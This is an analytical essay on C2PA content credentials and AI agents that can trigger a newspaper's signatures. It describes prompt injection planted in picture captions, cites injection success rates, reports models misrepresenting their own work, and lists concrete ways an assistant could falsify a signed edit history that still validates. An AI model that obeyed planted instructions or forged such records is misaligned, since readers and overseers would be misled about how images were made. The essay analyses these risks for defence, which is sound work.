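The identity assertion goes further, because it has its own signature. It comes from the Creator Assertions Working Group, part of an industry body called the Decentralized Identity Foundation. Version 1.3 is the newest, according to the foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026). The main changes from version 1.2 are that it drops `expected_countersigners` and similar fields, which nobody is known to have implemented, and reports the results of certificate checks differently. The 2024 draft of version 1.1 explains the basic design and its intended meaning.

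A credential holder, such as the picture editor with a key of her own, signs a data structure called `signer_payload`. It contains the hashes of the assertions she wants to endorse and of the hard binding, which ties her signature to this particular picture. The identity assertion containing her signature then goes into the manifest with the other assertions, and the claim generator signs the claim, which covers the whole set. Her signature can cover less than the Courier's. She might endorse the list of actions but not the alternative text, which a colleague endorses instead. One identity assertion can also cover another, as when a newspaper endorses a photographer's credential.

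The Creator Assertions Working Group states that the signature should generally reflect the named actor's "authorization of or active participation in" producing the file, as the endorsed assertions describe it. The same kind of signature can therefore come from an editor who approved a picture without touching it or from a retoucher who did all the work but had no say in publishing it. Neither authorizing the work nor taking part in it means that the person checked the assertions. The group has noticed a similar ambiguity in the word "creator". In August 2026 the Decentralized Identity Foundation reported that a task force on definitions had split the term into "content creator" and "asset creator".

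The meaning of a signature depends on who can trigger it. The draft defines a credential holder as the actor that has signature authority over an identifier, and actors may be software. An assistant that can obtain signatures with the picture editor's key is therefore a credential holder, while the editor remains the named actor.

A signature can be automatic and still involve the signer's active participation. In one of the draft's examples, a photojournalist links her camera to a digital wallet, and the camera records her identity in every picture she takes. She clearly participates, because she presses the shutter. When the assistant decides what gets signed, the editor doesn't have to do anything first. The signature is equally valid whether she approved this picture a minute earlier, told the assistant last spring to sign routine pictures in her name, or left the wallet unlocked. Last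 spring's instruction is authorisation of a sort, but it hardly extends to deleting a bystander.

The draft overstates the link between the named actor and the endorsed assertions when it calls that link "non-repudiable", meaning that the actor can't later deny it. Although the editor can't plausibly deny that her key signed the manifest, she can deny signing it herself, and her denial may be true if an agent had access to the key.

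Many individuals have no certificate of their own. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, organisations such as news publishers can sign identity assertions with a certificate, while individuals can use an identity claims aggregator. This service collects evidence, such as control of a social media account, and vouches for the person, so the reader must trust the aggregator too. The initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* notes that a valid signature on an aggregator's credential proves only that whoever controls the issuer's identifier signed it. The initiative's software library therefore treats aggregators as untrusted unless they are on an explicit list.

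Even a reliable aggregator verifies only who the person is, not what she did. Yakoa (2025), a company proposing additions of its own, observed that the named actor certifies her own role and concluded that the resulting statement "merits limited trust". If the assistant files the request, the editor hasn't even certified her role herself.

The working group wants readers to treat an identity assertion as a trust signal independent of the claim generator's. How much the second signature adds depends on whether it is independent. In the previous section's invented example, the words "human edits only" raised the odds that a picture had no AI edits from 9:1 to 29.7:1. Suppose the picture editor also examines each picture, and signs 99% of those without AI edits and 30% of those with them, whatever the assistant has written. Her signature multiplies the odds by 3.3 again, to about 98:1, and raises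 the probability from 0.967 to 0.99. If instead the assistant triggers her signature every time it writes the words, the probability stays at 0.967. In both cases, the reader sees two valid signatures from two different keys.

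## What it means for an AI agent to hold signing authority

The assistant could trigger the picture editor's signature without having her key. It can also trigger the newspaper's signature without having that key, and at a careful newspaper it could sign only this way. The assistant holds signing authority, which is the practical power to get a signature from a key.

An agent has signing authority over a particular statement if it can get the key to sign a manifest containing that statement, and nobody and nothing else decides whether the statement belongs there. The agent loses some of this authority if a picture editor reads the list of edits before publication, or if a program writes the list from its own records. The Courier's assistant might have signing authority over "this picture has only human edits" but not over "this picture came from a camera".

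### Authority, possession and theft

A program can get signatures without holding the private key, and some organisations never let the key leave the service that signs with it. *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026) describes such a service from the certificate company DigiCert. A program sends the service a file, an account number, an API key (a kind of password for software) and a role such as "publisher", and gets the signed file back. Whoever has the API key therefore has signing authority, however well the service guards the private key.

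Ordinary computers have the same gap. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), reports that most platforms have hardware that prevents anyone from copying a key out, but that protection against an unauthorised application using the key is "very limited". Such an application can sign on behalf of the real user.

That is still a break-in, unlike the Courier's case. Someone who steals a key signs against the wishes of the owner named on the certificate. The owner can revoke the certificate, and people who hear about the theft know which signatures to doubt. At the Courier, nobody has stolen or forged anything. The certificate names the newspaper, which owns the key and authorised the assistant to use it. Even a perfect defence against unauthorised applications would therefore let the assistant sign.

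A thief can also gain signing authority without taking the signing key, by copying the API key. The Courier could then cancel the API key and keep its certificate, but any false manifests signed before the cancellation would still validate.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates an agent's access to data from its rights to use tools and take actions. The distinction applies well to signing, because a newspaper whose only rule is that the assistant may not read the key file has restricted the assistant's access to data but not what it can sign with the key.

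Many agents can handle Content Credentials without signing authority. MCP Playground's directory entry *Content Credentials (C2PA) MCP Server* describes an official connector between AI agents and C2PA software and lists only reading and verifying as its functions. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA Python library* can also create and sign manifests, with assertions that the calling program adds.

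### Four ways to connect an assistant to a key

How much an AI agent can get signed depends on which software controls its access to the signing key and on what that software has observed directly.

| Arrangement | What the assistant can word freely | What software fixes from its own observation |
|---|---|---|
| **Signing tool:** the assistant edits the picture, writes the assertions and sends both to a tool that signs | The edits, their source types, the programs used, the times, the descriptions | Hashes of the files; whether the earlier file's manifest passes its checks |
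| **Recording editor:** the assistant operates an editing program that logs its own actions and signs on export | Whatever the program lets a user type in | The operations that the program carried out |
| **Hosted generator:** an online service makes or alters the picture and signs the result automatically | The prompt | That this service generated or altered the picture |
| **Key file:** the assistant can read the private key | Every assertion, and the claim itself | Nothing, except what outsiders have signed, such as the camera's manifest and the time-stamp |

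In its implementation guidance, C2PA describes a claim generator as adding a manifest to reflect the changes it has made. The recording editor and the hosted generator fit that description, but a signing tool doesn't, because it signs an account of changes that another program made.

The documentation for DigiCert's *Media Signing Library*, version 2.0.0, clearly specifies who supplies what. Other programs call the library to get media signed through DigiCert's service. Suppose the assistant crops, recolours and fills in the photograph elsewhere, then sends the result to the library and declares the camera original as the parent file.

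The library, rather than the assistant, controls some steps. It chooses the opening action, here `c2pa.opened`, and rejects any request that supplies one. It hashes the camera original, checks its manifest and records any failures. It also limits the source type to a list of 19 values.

The assistant chooses the source type from a vocabulary that includes "digital capture" and "human edits". It also supplies the list of later actions, with the name and version of the software that performed each one, a description of up to 4,096 characters and the claimed time of the action. The documentation requires the source type to describe how the content really arose, but the check it describes only confirms that the value is in the vocabulary. The library has both pictures, but the caller provides the account of what happened between them.

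When a history begins with `c2pa.opened`, the library always sets the completeness flag, `allActionsIncluded`, to true. The assistant could therefore produce the dishonest manifest just by leaving out the generative removal, and the library would add the claim that nothing was missing. An entry that software sets automatically is only as reliable as the information the software has about the event, and here the library had no information about the editing.

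The caller also declares whether a human reviewed the output. The oversight field can be set to `human_validated`, which DigiCert defines as meaning that a person reviewed and approved the AI-generated output. The assistant can put that value in the request like any other. The library marks custom assertions as "gathered" because their data come from the caller, and the same reason applies to a list of edits.

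One request can produce both signatures discussed in the previous section. If the program's settings contain an identity credential and its PIN, the caller can ask for an identity assertion, and the library obtains the identity signature along with the ordinary one. The library also offers a two-step version, in which the application gets the identity signature from its own signer. A newspaper could involve a person in that step, but it could also automate it.

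Some signing tools are packaged as "skills", which are instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads when a task calls for them. One skill listed in the SkillsMP directory, *sign-ai-media*, is for labeling AI-generated media, so its default source type is "AI-generated". The caller must name the software that made the picture, and may also choose any of 16 preset source types, including "capture" and "human-edited", and override the name of the claim generator. Under the skill's instructions, the agent checks after signing that the output contains the manifest. Another skill, *c2pa-metadata*, is for marketing departments and takes the human reviewer's name as a command-line option.

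The assistant has much less control over the edit list when it works in a recording editor, a program that logs the edits it makes. If the assistant crops the photograph and runs the generative fill inside the program, the program records both edits because it performed them. The assistant can't drop the fill from the list unless the program lets users edit the list.

But if the program can't distinguish an agent from a person, it may label the assistant's retouching as human edits. It also records only the edits made inside it. If the assistant removed the bystander in a different program and then opened the result in this one, the record would accurately list the crop and colour adjustment but omit the removal.

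According to Adobe's *C2PA metadata in Marketo Engage*, the company's marketing software automatically attaches C2PA metadata when someone generates or edits an image with its generative tools. An assistant using a hosted generator like this can choose the prompt, but it has no field for claiming that a camera took the picture.

It matters that the service runs on somebody else's computers. Starling Lab's *Comfy C2PA Signer* (2025) also signs at the moment of generation, inside ComfyUI, an open-source program for building image-generation workflows. It records the models and parameters, which it can observe, and the author, whose name someone has to supply. But people commonly run ComfyUI on their own machines, and Young and colleagues note that most operating systems let a computer's administrator modify or replace any program, including a claim generator. They consider phones easier to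 secure because current phones can protect the signing program from their owners and report whether it is running unmodified. On a desktop computer, an agent with administrator rights can make the generator arrangement close to holding the key file.

Both skills accept the path to a private key. In effect, *c2pa sign* does too. It is a module for the website software Drupal that signs media when someone uploads or publishes them. According to its page, the underlying tool can't use an outside signing service, so the tool needs access to the certificate and key. An agent that runs such tools under the same user account can probably read the key too.

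If the assistant has the key itself, it can sign without the tools and so avoid their restrictions. It can enter any claim generator name and record that the camera original passed every check when it didn't. It still can't produce the camera's own signature, or a token from an honest time-stamping authority with yesterday's date. But it can copy the key and keep using the copy, so cancelling the assistant's account would no longer be enough, and the Courier would have to revoke the certificate.

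Outside reviewers of agent skills may see little wrong with this. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *c2pa-metadata* (2026), an audit of the marketing skill, noted that the skill's examples put certificates and private keys on the command line, and rated it "safe".

If an assistant has several of these arrangements at once, its signing authority covers everything that any of them allows. Suppose the Courier gives it both a hosted generator that applies strict labels automatically and a general signing tool. The assistant can generate a picture, strip out the generator's manifest and submit the file to the signing tool as a photograph. The strict labels would constrain the assistant only if it had no other way to sign.

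### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described how a compiler destroyed a company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write to a directory of system files because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

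The compiler was acting for both the company and the customer. No one broke into the system, but the compiler used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

A signing service is in the same position as the compiler. It has permission to sign as the Courier, and its callers tell it what to sign. In DigiCert's library, a request that doesn't name a user runs in the context of the API key, so a picture editor and an AI assistant following instructions in a stranger's email can send requests that the service can't tell apart.

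The assistant can also be a confused deputy. Suppose a picture agency's caption contains an instruction for AI tools to label the image as an unedited photograph. The caption's writer can't sign as the Courier, but the assistant can. If it obeys the instruction, it uses the newspaper's authority for the writer's purpose, and the signing service then does what the assistant asks. Neither step exceeds any permission that the software checks.

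Hardy's solution was for the customer to give the compiler a token that both identified the output file and carried the customer's own right to write to it. The compiler would use that token for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. A customer without rights to the billing file would have no token for it. For the Courier, the equivalent would be permission to sign one specific picture with one specific history, issued by someone entitled to approve it. Certification and signing rules can partly provide this.

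Language models make the problem harder because the picture editor's request and the agency's caption both reach the model as text, whereas Hardy's compiler received the file name in a separate field. The analogy also covers only some false manifests. If the picture editor, who has the right to publish the photograph, tells the assistant to call it unedited when it was edited, the manifest is false even though nobody has misused another person's authority.

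### How a false statement comes to be signed

A false statement can enter the record before the assistant does anything. If a freelancer removed the bystander and sent the Courier a file without a manifest, the assistant could describe its own work perfectly and still sign a history that omits the most important edit. Automation can make this gap harder to notice by signing old, unprotected information. For example, the script *c2pa helper* extracts a file's ordinary metadata, uses it to write a manifest, and signs the manifest. Anyone could have changed that metadata before it was signed, and the signature only makes later changes detectable.

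The assistant or its tools can also make unintentional mistakes. The assistant might lack the information that a "remove object" button uses a generative model, or it might mix up two files in a batch. The marketing skill *c2pa-metadata* has such mistakes built in. It translates "AI used, such as upscaling, but no semantic change" into the source type `minorHumanEdits`, which credits a person with what an AI model did. It also labels fully AI-generated content `algorithmicMedia`, although the vocabulary has a separate term, `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, for the output of trained models. An agent that follows the skill faithfully would repeat these errors on every picture.

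Sometimes a person asks the agent for a false statement. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments on how people and machines behave in that situation. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to language models or to other people, and the models were far more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

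The result about vague goals may carry over from die rolls for small stakes to a newspaper's photo desk, even though an editor there risks their name and job. An editor who would never type "human edits only" under an AI-altered picture might well tell an assistant to "keep the label simple".

An outsider can also plant instructions in material the agent reads, such as a caption, a web page or an email, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. In August 2025, when Anthropic introduced a version of its Claude model that could operate a web browser, it published results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them.

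An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed, and someone who regularly supplies pictures to the Courier gets many attempts. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives Anthropic's results on a set of prompt-injection attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and in 63% with a hundred.

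*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants launched 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks on 22 AI agents in 44 simulated deployments. More than 60,000 attacks, about one in thirty, made an agent violate its policy. The participants were trying hard and learning as they went. The figure includes attacks by the agent's own user, so it doesn't isolate planted attacks. None of the three evaluations measured whether an agent would put a false entry in an edit history. That may be easier to obtain than the purchases and data leaks that such tests often involve, because a wrong label doesn't look dangerous.

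An attacker also chooses which pictures carry his instructions, so the false labels would appear on a picture of a minister, for example, rather than one of a flower show.

The last cause is that agents sometimes misreport their own work, even when no outsider or dishonest user is involved. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tested for this by removing the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that, in conversations representative of real use, o3 misrepresented what it had done or how it had reasoned in 4.8% of answers, and GPT-5 in 2.1%.

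The research organisation Transluce had found a cruder form of this in April 2025, when it examined a pre-release version of o3. The model repeatedly claimed to have run code it had no means of running. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside the chat. When testers questioned such claims, it often made up more details to defend them.

This is the failure most relevant to the signing tool, because an assistant that writes an edit history is reporting on its own work. The percentages are dated, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models. They also can't replace the invented error rates in the earlier example, because answering a question about a missing chart is a different task from listing three edits the software has just made. Still, they show that an agent can give a fluent account of steps it didn't take, so the fluency of an edit history isn't evidence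 that it is accurate.

The signing tool's caller fills in the agent's name, among other things, so *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, overstates what the tool can do when it says that C2PA lets others verify which agent produced a piece of content. Better records of the agent's identity would not settle the matter. The survey argues more persuasively that provenance can establish where an agent came from and how its makers built it, but can't prove why the agent acts as it does or whether its behaviour matches what its principal intended.

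As of October 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an AI agent issuing a misleading C2PA manifest on its own initiative. The closest is an experiment in which Nemecek and colleagues signed AI-generated images with two manifest templates. One disclosed the AI origin, while the other named a fictitious "PhotoEditor/2.0", described the picture as edited and left out the source type. They used the same key and self-issued certificate for both, and did not have to break the cryptography. The experiment shows that the signing step accepts a misleading manifest, but not how often an agent would write one, because the researchers wrote the template themselves.

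The lack of known cases is weak evidence that AI agents don't sign false histories. To discover that the Courier's signed history was false, someone would have to compare the published photograph with the camera original. They would then need the newspaper's own logs to find out whether the assistant, its instructions or a person was responsible.

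## Misleading edit histories under a valid signature

A picture's edit history usually runs through several manifests. The history of the Courier's picture starts in the camera's manifest, where the first entry is `c2pa.created`, and continues in the newspaper's manifest, where the first entry is `c2pa.opened`. C2PA calls these two entries inception actions. A manifest can have only one, so each stage of the history begins with either new content or one earlier file. A reader can trace a picture back by following each `c2pa.opened` to the ingredient it points to.

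C2PA has fewer rules for the later entries. Each needs a name, either from the standard list or from the software's maker. The time, the tool and a free-text description are optional. C2PA also doesn't specify the order of these entries, so a reader can't tell from the Courier's list whether the assistant cropped the picture before or after it removed the bystander.

An ingredient can be the parent that someone opened to make the new file, a component that someone placed in the picture, or an input to a process, such as a prompt. The source type, `digitalSourceType`, can describe how someone made a new file or a later edit. For the removal of the bystander, the best value is `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. The source code of *c2pa 0.79.4*, an open-source C2PA library, defines this value as enhancement or correction with a generative model, such as inpainting (filling in part of a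 picture).

### Four ways to alter the Courier's history

The AI assistant can mislead a reader with small changes to the edit history. In every version below, the manifest still contains the line "all actions included: yes".

| Version | List of actions | Parent file |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Opened; crop; colour adjustment; edit with generative AI | Camera original |
| AI edit omitted | Opened; crop; colour adjustment | Camera original |
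| AI edit relabelled | Opened; crop; colour adjustment; edit by humans | Camera original |
| AI-labelled ingredient dropped | Opened; crop; colour adjustment | Camera original, although the assistant opened a different file |
| Steps merged | Opened; edit, "prepared for publication" | Camera original |

If the assistant omits the AI edit, the manifest is nearly the same as the misleading one in the earlier example. That manifest would be accurate for a picture that the assistant had only cropped and recoloured, so a validator has no grounds to report an error.

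The omission makes the edit history false only when the completeness flag, `allActionsIncluded`, is true, which means that nobody performed any other action on the file. When the flag is false or missing, C2PA lets readers assume that there were other actions, so the same list would be incomplete but not false. A comment in *actions assertion.proto*, part of Google's published C2PA code, requires the flag to have a value before a manifest counts as conformant. Software must then set the flag to true or false, but it can still set it to true when the list is incomplete.

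Relabelling the AI edit also passes validation, because C2PA's checks on actions don't cover the source type. The library defines `humanEdits` as work "by one or more humans using non-generative tools", so the label would be wrong about both who did the work and how. The relabelling might be easy to spot if the assistant leaves its own name in the `softwareAgent` field, because the entry would then name an AI assistant but credit humans with the work. A program could flag that contradiction, but C2PA's rules don't require it to.

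Even an honest assistant may have trouble labelling its crop. "Human edits" is wrong because no human made the crop, and the generative labels are wrong because no model generated any pixels. The closest term, `algorithmicallyEnhanced`, is for algorithmic corrections that a human initiated or configured and that leave the main content unchanged. The honest manifest avoids the problem by omitting the crop's source type.

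To drop an AI-labelled ingredient, the assistant needs a slightly different workflow. Suppose it sends the photograph to an online service, which removes the bystander and returns the file with a signed manifest that labels the removal as AI work. The assistant then crops and recolours that file in Photo Desk. The Courier's own list can truthfully include only the opening, the crop and the colour adjustment, because the AI label is in the ingredient's manifest. C2PA's guidance is much the same for a person who retouches an AI-generated picture. The new manifest labels the retouching as human edits, while the AI label stays with the earlier file.

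The assistant can't just delete the ingredient, because a validator rejects the manifest unless `c2pa.opened` points to exactly one parent. Google's *actions assertion validator* also ties this action to a parent file. But the assistant can name the camera original as the parent. A validator then checks that the parent exists and that the camera's manifest is sound, but it can't check whether the assistant opened that file. If the service's manifest is still in the manifest store, C2PA tells validators to ignore it because nothing refers to it any more.

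A cruder method is to strip the service's manifest, which also removes the camera's, and open the bare file. The validator then returns the informational code `ingredient.unknownProvenance`. A careful reader might notice that the history starts with a file of unknown origin, but many accurate histories do too.

C2PA also lets software remove information from earlier manifests, for example to protect a person's privacy. This is called redaction. Software must not redact a list of actions from an earlier manifest, and a validator rejects the new claim if it does. Software may redact an ingredient assertion, and that ingredient's manifest is then removed too unless something else refers to it. The new claim must list what the software removed, so the reader can see that an ingredient is missing, but not whether it had an AI label.

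Merging the steps is the hardest alteration to call false. `c2pa.edited` is C2PA's general name for changes that affect a picture's meaning, and it arguably covers the crop, the colour adjustment and the removal. The completeness flag might even be true, but the merged entry still misleads the reader because it has no source type.

C2PA accepts summaries in principle. Its guidance says that software that prunes or summarises a branch of a file's history can put a source type on the ingredient that represents the branch. The assistant could likewise keep the AI label on its merged entry. A validator can't tell whether a summary has lost such a label, because the separate steps are gone.

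### Changes that the signer never saw

The assistant made or ordered all the edits in these four examples. But sometimes the edit missing from the history happened before the file reached the Courier, in a program that ignores Content Credentials. C2PA's explainer gives the example of an unrecorded crop and says the next signer "implicitly attests" to the change.

Suppose a freelancer removes the bystander in such a program, which leaves the camera's manifest in the file. The assistant opens the file, adjusts the colour and gets it signed. On opening the file, Photo Desk finds that the picture no longer matches the camera's hard binding and records the failure in the ingredient assertion. C2PA's validation rules require a later validator to return that failure with its own results. The manifest therefore contains evidence of an unrecorded change, while the explainer treats the signature as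 support for that change.

An app may not show the reader this evidence. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Validating manifests*, the initiative's software stores the results of checking an ingredient with that ingredient and reports only errors that aren't already recorded there. An app that looks only at the reported errors could therefore miss the mismatch. If the freelancer's program had removed the camera's manifest, Photo Desk would have had nothing to compare, and the validator would report only an ingredient of unknown provenance.

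It is also unclear what the Courier is attesting to when it signs a picture with an unrecorded change. An explicit assertion describes an event, such as a crop, that either happened or didn't. An unrecorded change has no description, so at most the Courier is saying it is willing to publish the picture as it is. That can mean something if a picture editor compared the photograph with the original or questioned the freelancer, but it means much less if an assistant signed automatically without seeing the earlier version.

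The next signer can't tell from a cropped file what else someone did to it, even though the crop in C2PA's example sounds harmless. If the assistant signs every file it receives, it will sign a photo with a bystander removed as well as one that was only cropped, and readers won't be able to tell from the signature which edit was made. The Courier could prevent this by having Photo Desk refuse files with failed ingredients, or by sending those files to a person.

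The completeness flag adds to the confusion because C2PA defines it as covering the actions "performed on the asset" without specifying a starting point. A reader who takes this literally will conclude that nobody removed anything, which contradicts the idea that the signer attests to unlisted changes. The sensible reading is that the flag covers only what happened after the software opened the file.

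An honest assistant could record a gap in the edit history with C2PA's `c2pa.unknown` action, which means that something happened but the claim generator can't specify what. However, published validation code from Google records a failure when it finds this action. Google may have good reasons to discourage a vague label, but a newspaper that discloses an unexplained change would fail a check that it could pass by leaving the change out.

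### Checking the manifest against a watermark

A reader can't discover the omitted AI edit from the manifest alone, but the picture may contain evidence of it. Some generative tools add a watermark, an invisible pattern in the pixels that suitable software can detect. If a picture has an AI watermark but its manifest mentions only ordinary editing, either the watermark or the manifest is misleading.

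In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues tested a way to find such contradictions. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, with the model's built-in watermark turned off, and added their own watermark with Pixel Seal, a Meta tool that hides 256 bits in a picture. To detect the watermark, they decoded the bits and measured the fraction that were correct. An unmarked picture should score about 0.5, the same as guessing, and they counted the watermark as present above 0.75.

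The researchers signed the pictures with the honest and misleading manifest templates described earlier. Before signing some of the misleading versions, they degraded the pictures in ways common online. They compressed one set as JPEGs at quality 80. They cropped another by 10% around the centre and enlarged it again. To imitate a shared screenshot, they shrank the third set to 75%, compressed it at quality 70 and restored its size. This gave seven groups of 500, or 3,500 test cases.

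| Watermark | Manifest | Degradation | Lowest share of correct bits | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | None | 0.410 | No signal |
| Yes | None | None | 0.973 | Watermark only |
| Yes | Discloses AI | None | 0.973 | Verified synthetic |
| Yes | Misleading | None | 0.973 | Authenticated fake |
| Yes | Misleading | JPEG compression | 0.973 | Authenticated fake |
| Yes | Misleading | Crop and resize | 0.902 | Authenticated fake |
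| Yes | Misleading | Simulated screenshot | 0.906 | Authenticated fake |

The joint check tests whether a file has a valid manifest, whether that manifest discloses AI generation, and whether the watermark is present. A picture counts as an "authenticated fake" if it has an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't disclose AI generation. The check classified all 3,500 cases correctly.

Nemecek and colleagues also submitted one of their pictures to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool, which did not check for the watermark. The tool reported no Content Credential when the picture had no manifest, identified it as AI-generated when it had the honest manifest, and displayed it as human-edited when it had the misleading one.

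### What the perfect score covers

The score shows that this watermark survived these three kinds of degradation, and that simple rules can then find the contradiction. It is much weaker evidence of how often the check would raise a false alarm. The researchers report a false-positive rate of zero for authenticated fakes, but their design hardly allowed any other result. The check can give this verdict only to a picture with a valid manifest that lacks an AI disclosure, and every picture outside the misleading groups had either no manifest or an honest disclosure.

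The experiment did not include real photographs with honest manifests and no watermark, which would have been a better test of false alarms. False detections on such photographs are probably rare, since none of the 500 unmarked pictures reached the threshold. If the decoded bits behave like coin tosses, the chance that at least 192 of 256 are right is less than one in a hundred trillion.

The rule about disclosure is a more likely source of false alarms. The check looks only for the source type `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, C2PA's term for media that a model created entirely. The Courier's honest manifest would use the composite label for its generative fill. If the fill left a watermark, a validator that applied the published rule literally would flag the honestly labeled picture as an authenticated fake. Accepting all the generative source types would fix this. The check would also need to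 read the ingredients' manifests, because an honest AI label may be there.

The check also requires a readable watermark. The researchers knew which watermark they had added and which 256 bits to expect, but an outside reader would need a suitable detector for each tool the assistant might have used. Many tools don't add a watermark at all. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

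In the earlier invented example, 30 of the 921 pictures labelled "human edits only" had AI edits. If the joint check caught 38% of those 30, or about 11, and raised no false alarms, the probability that a remaining label is true would rise from 0.967 to about 0.98. This is only an illustration, because the 38% is a share of generators, not of pictures. An attacker can always get past the check by choosing a tool that doesn't add a watermark.

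An attacker can also try to remove the watermark. Genuine photographs don't have AI watermarks either, so nobody would find its absence suspicious, although Nemecek and colleagues argue that removal leaves an "observable absence". They acknowledge elsewhere that a lost watermark is arguably more dangerous than a contradiction, because the joint check then has no contradiction to detect. They also cite attacks that transplant watermarks, which someone might use to make an honestly signed photograph look fake.

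All 500 pictures were entirely synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how well a detector would find a small generative fill in a real photograph. A detected watermark also wouldn't show what the tool had changed, because removing a bystander could leave the same signal as smoothing a patch of sky.

Despite these limits, the joint check could be useful before signing. Nemecek and colleagues suggest C2PA could require signing software to look for existing watermarks. If the Courier's assistant left the generative fill out of the edit history by mistake, it would have no reason to remove the watermark, so Photo Desk could catch the omission and refuse to sign. The check would work better against careless agents than against determined attackers.

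The researchers' certificates were self-signed, so the manifests in the experiment were valid but not trusted, and Verify displayed an unrecognised-issuer warning. Nemecek and colleagues say that a certificate from a recognised authority would remove this warning but not the contradiction. They didn't test this, but it is likely because the warning concerns the certificate and not the edit history. The certification rules determine whether someone with such a certificate could get software to sign this template.

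### The missing opening action

The misleading template, as printed in the paper, also lacks a required opening action. Its only action is `c2pa.edited`, with no `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened` before it, and the paper mentions no parent ingredient. C2PA has required one of those two opening actions in every standard manifest since version 2.1 (September 2024). The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, which documents the software family the researchers used, also says that every manifest must start with one.

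A validator should therefore have noticed the missing opening action, but the specification is vague about what it should do next. In version 2.2, the list of checks for a standard manifest requires validators to reject a file with no hard binding or with two parents, and gives a failure code for each. The next item requires them to check for an opening action, but includes no failure code and doesn't mention rejection. Two programmers could reasonably handle a missing opening action differently.

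Nemecek and colleagues report all the misleading manifests as valid, and the only problem they mention from Verify concerns the issuer. Perhaps the signing software added an opening action that the paper doesn't show, or the validators didn't enforce the rule. The researchers may also have overlooked an error. The Content Authenticity Initiative warns developers that a manifest can load without an error but still have validation errors in a separate list, and the paper doesn't give the status codes.

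Checking for this flaw would not reliably catch a misleading edit history, because the flaw is easy to fix. The researchers could add a `c2pa.opened` action and list the AI picture as a parent file without a manifest. C2PA doesn't require a source type for that action, so the corrected manifest would have the required form and still not mention AI, although a validator would report that the parent's provenance is unknown.

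The paper understates how much its two templates differ. It describes the difference as one omitted field, but the misleading template also has a different action and software name. Deleting only the source type from the honest template would have left a manifest that still named Stable Diffusion XL as the software that created the picture.

### Whether C2PA requires disclosure

According to Nemecek and colleagues, the C2PA specification does not require disclosure of generative origins. C2PA's July 2026 white paper seems to contradict them. It says that the manifest of a newly generated AI file "shall contain, at minimum" a `c2pa.created` action with a source type that signals generative AI. If someone modified a file with generative AI, at least one later action or associated ingredient "shall" have a source type.

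The white paper can't settle the matter, because it gives precedence to the specification. But the specification already contained part of this duty. Version 2.2, published ten months before the experiment, says that a file from a generative model must start with `c2pa.created`, and that this action must have a source type with "an appropriate value". (C2PA isn't entirely consistent. In one of its own examples, a poster-making app records `c2pa.created` without a source type.)

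A generator that signs its own output has to disclose that the output is AI-generated. An editing program that opens an existing file must record `c2pa.opened`, but that action needs no source type, and the program doesn't have to search the pixels for a watermark. If the file arrives without a manifest, the program may not know that a model made it. Nemecek and colleagues are right that an AI picture can lose its label this way without anyone breaking the rules, but they go too far if they mean that C2PA never requires disclosure.

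A stricter rule, even one requiring signers to disclose every AI edit, would not by itself expose the Courier's dishonest manifest. A validator could easily check whether `c2pa.created` has a source type, although C2PA's validation steps don't include this check. But it could not check whether the source type is correct, or require one for an edit that the assistant never listed.

Such a rule can still make the manifest more informative if signers follow it, because the newspaper's process would then label fewer AI-edited pictures "human edits only".

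## False capture claims under a valid signature

The camera's manifest begins the history of the Courier's photograph with `c2pa.created` and the source type `digitalCapture`. Together these make a capture claim, an assertion that the content came from a camera, microphone or other sensor. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which maintains the vocabulary of source types, defines `digitalCapture` as capture from a real-life source with a digital camera or recording device. A validator can't test whether this claim is true, just as it can't test a claim that the image was cropped.

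### The key, the sensor and the scene

The words "captured by a camera" beside a photograph of a minister can suggest three different propositions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Proposition | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Key: this device's key signed the file | A signature that checks, a certificate for the device, and grounds for believing that nobody has copied the key |
| Sensor: this device's sensor recorded these pixels | Knowledge of how the device works, above all that only sensor data can reach the signing step |
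| Scene: the scene was what it appears to be | Evidence from outside the file, such as other pictures, witnesses and the photographer's own account |

The sensor proposition has to be read loosely. Every digital camera calculates colours and suppresses noise, and phones merge several frames into one picture, so no published photograph consists of raw sensor readings. A reader reasonably expects that everything visible in the picture came through this lens and that the camera added only ordinary processing.

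A capture claim can be right about which key signed a picture but wrong about whether the camera's sensor recorded it. This happens if somebody copies the key out of a camera and uses it to sign a drawing on a laptop. It also happened in September 2025, when a camera used its own key to sign pictures it hadn't taken. Even when the claim is right about both the key and the sensor, the picture can mislead viewers about the scene, as when a minister's staff pay a crowd to cheer.

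### The Nikon Z6 III

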